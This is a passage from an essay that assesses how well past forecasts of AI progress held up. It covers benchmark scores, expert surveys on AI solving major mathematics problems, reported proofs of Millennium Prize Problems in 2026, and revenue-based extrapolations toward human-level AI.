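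The experts' answer implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Kokotajlo estimated that it had recently been doubling every four months, which would have given a horizon of more than six hours by December. The panelists apparently expected progress to slow to its earlier pace.

Todd argues that underestimating AI progress was the common mistake of the past 18 months, and that he made it too. He joined LEAP's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest forecasters had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, several months before LEAP's panelists predicted lower scores for the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached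 53% by the end of 2025.

He traces part of the error to the way people read test scores. At low scores, steady progress tends to multiply a score, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who reads the first rise as "two points" will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. He estimates that what those leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, even though events moved more slowly than it described. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

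Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so a record of fast progress supports his own case. He does report that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high. His ranking agrees with the institute's check of its 2022 tournament, but both have the same weakness, which is that groups with early dates score well when AI advances quickly, whatever their reasons.

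The leaders' optimism can still make their forecasts less accurate if the delay is long. Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI, which many would call AGI, for early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that it will be clear by mid-2027 that this forecast was wrong, and that AI will by then have perhaps doubled the speed of research engineering at the leading companies. If METR's November estimate is right, the prediction about engineering speed was too cautious. Doubling a company's overall rate of progress takes more than doubling its engineers' speed, because experiments also need computing power.

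### The forecasts for mathematics

The largest known forecasting errors were about mathematics, and several groups made them. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In the December 2024 ESPAI, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of that rank was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several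 checking programs had confirmed it.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | New theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | New theorems worthy of a top journal | 2037 |
| ESPAI, 2024 | An open problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% by 2040 |

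The date researchers gave in 2016 for AI proving new theorems was forty years too late, and the date given in 2022 was eleven years too late. The 2024 date was 28 years too late, since the milestone was reached less than two years after the survey. Alexander's verdict of "just right" could not have accounted for this error, because the milestone had not yet been reached in 2023.

LEAP (2025) put its question to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert's 60%, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, is not wrong merely because the event came early. But if the yearly chance is constant, 60% by the end of 2040 leaves only about 6% for the first year:

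1 − 0.4^(1/15.3) ≈ 0.06

Todd's own forecast was 7% by December 2027. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly calibrated. The FrontierMath scores strengthen the evidence because they were also far above the experts' forecasts, although both results may reflect the same mistake about mathematics.

Todd says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and ideas that are truly new. In 2012 Armstrong used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it needed an insight. The case supports his claim about forecasting, but it is less clear whether the solution came from an insight in the usual sense. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than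 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

That attempt also matters for Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity, under which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't know why. They lack that explanation for one theorem, and they can still inspect its statement and the programs that checked the proof.

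A 28-year error in the forecast for one task does not imply the same error in the forecast for HLMI, because HLMI's date depends on the last task machines master.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2054 and to master the last manual skill in 2050. Her HLMI date should be 2054, the later of the two. If AI instead solves the problem in 2026, her HLMI date should move only to 2050, unless the surprise also changes her forecast for manual skills.

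Whether it should change her mind depends on why AI succeeded early in mathematics. A computer can check a proof at every step, so a system can try many approaches and learn which ones work. Surgery, management and most scientific experiments give slower and less certain feedback. But many researchers had expected problems of this rank to be among the last AI would master, and the 2023 ESPAI forecast placed them three years after HLMI. Anyone who expected HLMI late mainly because deep original thought seemed out of reach now has much less reason to do so.

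### From short forecasts to a distant date

The AI Futures Project points out that the AI Digest forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The survey's results undermine this inference, because people who expected HLMI after 2030 made forecasts that were as accurate as those of people who expected it earlier, and very slightly more so. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree largely on this point. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away.

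Benchmarks are also simpler than real work. The tasks in RE-Bench have clear feedback and rarely involve managing several jobs at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. AI can therefore beat the human score on such a test long before it can run a research laboratory.

A short-range result is better evidence about a distant date when a model connects the two. The AI researcher Tom Davidson built a model that estimates how much computation AGI requires and how much automation speeds up research. It originally forecast AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than its inputs implied, and with updated inputs, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. However, its estimate of the computation AGI requires is still based on a comparison with the human brain, which no short-range score has tested.

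The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts of this kind have a surprisingly good record, citing the dates in the late 2020s that Kurzweil and Legg gave around 2000. Those dates have not arrived, so the forecasts look good only to someone who already believes that AGI is close, and they can't independently support that belief.

Revenue may measure AI's usefulness better than test scores do, since customers pay for work they value. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading companies' revenue at roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of $30.4 billion would make the date only about four months earlier. The project gives this calculation some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually leveled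 off.

AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters expected for this period. The Singularity has therefore not begun under definitions that require a transformed economy. The lack of an effect is weak evidence about when a large one will come, because many people who forecast early dates also expected the economy to continue much as normal until AI could do most of the work.

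The dates in the November forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive well before the 2040s, but a missed forecast might not prove much either. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if, without any slowdown, nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028. If companies or governments slow AI development before then, the forecasts' main condition will not hold, and nobody will be able to score them.
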